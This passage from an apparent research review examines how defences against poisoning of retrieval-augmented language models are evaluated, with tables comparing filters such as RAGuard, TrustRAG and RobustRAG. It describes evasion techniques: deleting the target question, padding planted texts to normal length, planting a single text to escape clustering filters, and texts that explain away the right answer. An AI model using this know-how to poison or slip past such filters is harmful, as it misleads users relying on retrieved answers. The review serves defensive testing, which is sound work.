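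Many published tests use planted texts that contain the target question, which accidentally marks them as planted. The code released with *PoisonedRAG* puts the question at the start of every planted text, which raises the text's relevance score. Kumar and Sahaym examined how 21 evaluations of defences made their planted texts. They verified that eight used texts containing the target question. Five others used texts with another mark, such as unusual length or a repeated passage. Two used texts without the question, and the published material on the remaining six was inconclusive. Twelve of the 21 gave no false-positive rate at the operating point.

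Planted texts can be very easy to detect. In one evaluation, they had 119 to 162 words and every clean passage had exactly 100, so counting words gives an AUROC of 0.999.

A feature that gives away planted text inflates a defence's score only if the defence can use it. The tests of RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG repeated the planted text several times, but both methods compare answers, so the repetition probably didn't raise their scores.

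### Removing the question

Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from each of the original planted texts for Natural Questions and changed nothing else. The retriever still returned 93% of the texts, compared with 99% before, so an attacker would lose little by leaving the question out. The table shows the share of planted texts each filter missed and the share of clean documents it removed.

| Filter | Missed, with question | Missed, without | Clean removed, with question | Clean removed, without |
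|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only for the question | 0.0% | 88.2% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0.0% | 7.0% | 14.9% | 15.3% |

RAGuard scores how predictable the two halves of a passage are and how closely the passage matches the question. Its miss rate quadrupled, and its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758. On texts that contained the question, a crude check for the question did better than RAGuard, so a good score on those texts is weak evidence that a filter can detect false content.

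TrustRAG and RAGDefender withstand the attack better because they look for groups of similar passages. But the planted passages form such a group because the attack plants five texts on the same question. If an attacker plants only one, these filters have no group to find.

Kumar and Sahaym also ran the released code of both methods on the five passages that the retriever ranked highest. With the question in place, all five were planted for 86 of the 100 questions, and TrustRAG left the prompt empty for 84. This counts as near-perfect removal, but with hardly any good documents to keep, the test can't show whether the filter distinguishes them from bad ones.

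### Ranking well and deciding badly

Suppose a filter removes every document with a suspicion score above 0.50. It gives two planted documents scores of 0.95 and 0.90 and two clean ones 0.10 and 0.05, so it removes only the planted documents. The attacker then rewords the planted documents, their scores fall to 0.30 and 0.25, and the filter lets both through. AUROC remains 1 because both still rank above the clean documents.

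This is roughly why Kumar and Sahaym's own detector missed nearly all of the altered medical texts, even though it still ranked them well. The planted texts were originally much shorter than the clean ones, so the researchers padded them to a normal length with shuffled words, which added no meaning. Padding raised the share of planted texts that reached the model from zero to 94%. With a threshold chosen to remove 5% of clean documents, the detector would have missed only 32.1% of them.

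A new threshold can repair some of the damage, but the operator has to know that the old one has failed. An operator without examples of the new attack could set the threshold from the scores of clean documents. In a version of the test padded with ordinary sentences, this reduced the miss rate from 98.3% to 75.0% but also removed another 1.5% of clean documents.

When both the question and the difference in length were removed, the detector ranked medical texts no better than chance (AUROC 0.503), so changing the threshold would not help. However, the retriever returned only 18% of those texts, so most of the attacks failed before they reached the filter.

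The type of padding also mattered, because RAGuard measures how predictable the text is and padding changes that directly. RAGuard missed 51.9% of the planted texts with ordinary sentences as padding, but none with shuffled words of the same length. Testing only ordinary sentences could have made length look like the cause of RAGuard's failure.

### How many clean documents a filter removes

A filter can miss few bad documents by removing nearly everything, so its false-positive rate, the share of clean documents it removes, matters as much. The filters that Kumar and Sahaym tested removed between 0.3% and 42.0% of clean documents, averaged over four collections. One of them, DRS, was set to remove 1% but removed 10.3%.

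A consistency filter based on ReliabilityRAG removed 42.0% of clean documents and missed 92% of planted ones on average, so it removed clean documents more often than planted ones. If five of each were retrieved, these rates would leave about 4.6 planted and 2.9 clean documents, raising the planted share from 50% to 61%.

This poor result is weak evidence of how ReliabilityRAG performs as designed. Up to five of the ten candidate texts were planted, far more than the one in five that ReliabilityRAG's main guarantee covers. The re-implementation also seems to have compared whole documents, whereas the original compares short answers.

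### Base rates

Most of the documents a filter removes can be clean even when its false-positive rate is low. If 10 of the 10,000 documents in a collection are planted, a filter that detects 90% of planted documents with a 5% false-positive rate would remove 9 planted documents and about 500 clean ones.

| | Documents | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Clean | 9,990 | about 500 | about 9,490 |
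| Total | 10,000 | about 509 | about 9,491 |

Only about 9 of the 509 removed documents, or 1.8%, are planted. In general, if *π* is the planted share of the collection, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the planted share of what the filter removes is

$$\frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The same filter looks far better in a test where half of the documents are planted, because 95% of the documents it removes are then planted. Its detection rate, false-positive rate and AUROC are the same in both cases. In the collection of 10,000, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the removed documents to be planted.

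Whether losing 500 documents is acceptable depends on what happens to them. At a minute each, a person could check all 509 in about eight and a half hours, which may be worthwhile for a medical collection. Deleting them automatically is riskier, since one of the 500 might be the only record of a fact.

A filter that runs on each question's results removes clean documents more gradually. If a question retrieves five clean documents and the filter's errors are independent, it removes at least one of them about 23% of the time. That may do no harm when several documents give the same answer, but the filter could remove the document if only one has the right answer.

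### Attackers who know the defence

Most tests use an attack designed before the defence existed, but a real attacker may learn which defence a system uses and adapt to it. Kumar and Sahaym tested their own detector against a simulated attacker who could find out whether a document got past it and revise the document up to a set limit. They then ran the other filters on the same revised documents.

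| Filter | Missed, ordinary texts | Missed, revised texts | Clean removed, ordinary | Clean removed, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own detector | 3.0% | 97.7% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| RAGuard | 16.2% | 89.7% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| RAGDefender | 0.0% | 36.8% | 4.0% | 23.9% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0.0% | 6.9% | 19.8% | 48.7% |

Their own detector failed almost completely, and they do not claim that it works as a defence. TrustRAG still caught most of the planted texts but removed nearly half of the clean documents. The attacker adapted only to the first detector, so the other results probably understate what a dedicated attacker could do.

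The paper says the ordinary texts in this test lacked the question, but their figures are much closer to its earlier results for texts that included it. If these texts did include the question, most of the increase in RAGuard's miss rate could come from deleting it, which alone had raised the rate to 76.3%.

### How far this study goes

The study is a small preprint study, covering four collections of 21,000 to 34,000 documents, one main retriever and 40 evaluation questions per collection. In three of the four collections, Kumar and Sahaym generated the planted texts from published templates. They expected a filter's miss rate to rise when they removed a mark that planted texts carried, but this prediction failed for 40 of 90 combinations of collection, attack and filter. The marks therefore help identify a test that is too easy, but they don't predict how well a particular filter will do.

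Most of the filters are also re-implementations, which can introduce errors. For example, a mistake in re-implementing DRS led an earlier draft to report that it removed 94.5% of clean medical documents. The corrected figure is 3.5%.

The study examined filters and didn't test whether the same telltale features also help written reasoning. They might, since a model that assesses each document could notice that a page opens with the user's question or repeats a sentence ten times. The strongest finding is still the effect of deleting the question, because that test used the original attack texts and changed nothing else.

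### Three kinds of defence against the same attacks

Two benchmarks each test three defences against the same attacks. RobustRAG uses voting, Astute RAG reconciles the documents with the model's knowledge, and InstructRAG uses written reasoning. The benchmarks probably run InstructRAG as a prompt, without its training. *DenialRAG* describes InstructRAG as sceptical instructions.

Zhang and colleagues tested seven defences with GPT-4o-mini and used a language model to judge the answers. The table gives their results on Natural Questions, averaged here over the seven attacks that aim for a specific wrong answer.

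| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 14% |
| Written reasoning (InstructRAG) | 50% | 45% |
| Reconciliation with memory (Astute RAG) | 52% | 40% |
| Voting (RobustRAG) | 27% | 43% |
| TrustRAG | 4% | 71% |

Voting roughly halved attack success compared with written reasoning, but it didn't produce more correct answers. With voting, about 30% of responses were neither correct nor the attacker's answer. Most of the five texts in the prompt were planted, so some of the correct answers under every defence probably came from the model's memory.

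The defences ranked differently against attacks that try to make the system refuse to answer. On average, three such attacks succeeded 25% of the time against voting, but only 2% against written reasoning and 3% against reconciliation with memory, so a defence can resist false answers well and still be vulnerable to these attacks.

*DenialRAG* plants only one text per question. Its new attack mentions the right answer and gives a false reason to reject it. Leaving out the rejection lowered attack success by 17 points on average, so the model seems to accept the explanation along with the claim. The paper also tests four older attacks. The next table shows this report's averages of the published rates for all five attacks, over 100 questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO.

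| Model | No defence | Sceptical instructions | Reconciliation with memory | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 70% | 55% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 60% | 30% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 40% | 26% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 69% | 21% | 58% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 20% | 8% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 46% | 17% | 43% | 9% |

Voting works on every model, which makes sense because one planted text can affect only one vote in five. Sceptical instructions do very little for Mistral-7B but help the newer models a lot. Reconciliation with memory is the least predictable defence, giving the best result in the table with GPT-5.2 but almost no protection with DeepSeek-V4-flash.

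Under voting, attacks succeeded more often on HotpotQA (30%) than on Natural Questions (15%) or MS-MARCO (11%). Voting itself may have caused some of these wrong answers. With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, all five attacks succeeded 12% to 16% of the time under voting, although their success rates without a defence ranged from 49% to 86%. Dahal and Xiong's finding that voting can introduce the attacker's answer also supports this possibility. To separate errors caused by voting from those caused by the attacks, one would have to measure how often voting gives the attacker's answer when no documents are planted.

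*DenialRAG* doesn't report accuracy under the defences, so a low attack success rate could partly reflect refusals to answer. Its loose matching may also overstate attack success against written reasoning. The attacker doesn't know which defence is in use, and the planted texts begin with the target question.

One older attack presents the false answer as a recent update. It succeeded 79% of the time on average against GPT-5.5 with no defence, compared with 40% for the new attack. This fits the earlier problem with outdated knowledge, since a model can't use its memory to rule out a change that might have happened after training.

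Moving the planted text within the prompt made almost no difference for the two small models tested. Putting the most trusted document first, which seemed promising in *MisleadQA*, may therefore not help against a text that explains away the right answer.

### Five planted texts or one

The two benchmarks overlap on the original *PoisonedRAG* attack with GPT-4o-mini and Natural Questions. The main difference is the number of planted texts.

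| Defence | Attack success with five texts (Zhang and colleagues) | Attack success with one text (*DenialRAG*) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 49% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 21% |
| Astute RAG | 58% | 21% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 13% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 43% |

TrustRAG went from the best defence to the worst when only one text was planted. The questions and scoring also differed, so the exact size of the drop isn't reliable, but it is too large to dismiss. It also fits the explanation that TrustRAG depends on planted texts resembling each other. The other three defences did better with one planted text, presumably because more good documents remained in the prompt. The number of planted texts used in a test can therefore affect which defence appears best.

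### Comparing and combining the two families

These benchmarks compare written reasoning with voting, in which every document counts equally. Neither includes a method that weights sources by their reliability, such as RA-RAG. Kumar and Sahaym added a trust score for each source to their detector, but in their data the source's identity perfectly revealed which documents were planted. They therefore don't count its results as evidence of detection.

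*Cordon-MAS* offers another indirect comparison, between voting and a prompt that tells the model to write out a check for contradictions. It tested each on 50 questions from Natural Questions and 50 claims from SciFact, a set of scientific claims. Voting reduced average attack success from 35% to 23%, and the written check reduced it from 34% to 24%. The difference between these reductions is far too small to favour either defence.

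A two-step prompt did better, at 10%. The model first classified the documents as dangerous or safe, then answered from memory if they were dangerous and from the documents if they were safe.

The paper also reports that the model with the written check said "I don't know" on 82% of the questions with planted texts. That figure and the model's 24% attack success rate add up to more than 100%. Perhaps some responses said "I don't know" and also gave the attacker's answer, or the two figures cover different questions. Either way, much of the protection seems to have come from the model not answering.

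Without a defence, attack success on SciFact was 62%, 54% and 43% in three different tables, all with the same model. A ten-point gap between two defences in separate tables therefore might not mean that one works better than the other.

*Cordon-MAS* comes close to combining the two families of defence, because it scores written claims by their support in other documents. In the main test over five datasets, attacks against it succeeded 2.1% of the time, compared with 14.3% for voting and 27.5% without a defence, but its refusal rate was high. When several planted documents supported each other, 70.3% got past the audit, so the combination is still vulnerable to copying, as RA-RAG's estimates are.

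In Pan and colleagues' test with fake news, ChatGPT did about four points better with both credibility labels and written assessment than with labels alone. This is a small hint that written assessment can help beyond what labels do, but the gain could be due to chance, and fake news articles differ from an attack aimed at one question.

These tests therefore provide no good evidence on whether source weighting works better than written reasoning, or on how much the two help when combined. A direct test would run one system in four versions: with neither defence, source weights only, written reasoning only, and both. All four would need the same questions, model and planted texts, and some of the planted texts should carry false source labels.

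### What a sound test must report

Several of the following requirements come from Kumar and Sahaym's proposed rules for testing filters. The others follow from the problems in the benchmarks above.

- **Accuracy and refusals, with and without an attack.** The scoring should also distinguish endorsing a false claim from merely mentioning it.
- **Miss rate and false-positive rate at the threshold in use.** AUROC can accompany them but can't replace them. The test should also state what share of documents was planted, so that a reader can work out what would happen in a collection where planted documents are rare.
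- **How the planted texts were made.** This includes how many contain the target question and how their length compares with that of clean documents. The test should remove each obvious mark in turn, then check that the retriever still returns the text and that the false claim is still in it.
- **Results for different numbers of planted texts.** One text and five texts reversed TrustRAG's position, and a method based on agreement needs a test in which the planted texts outnumber the good ones.
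- **An attacker who knows the defence.** For source weighting, that means forged labels and trusted sources that someone has taken over. For written reasoning, it means planted texts that supply a plausible reason to reject the right answer.
- **The number of questions and the margin of error.** With 50 questions and a rate near 50%, the margin is about 14 points either way, which is larger than many of the differences between defences.
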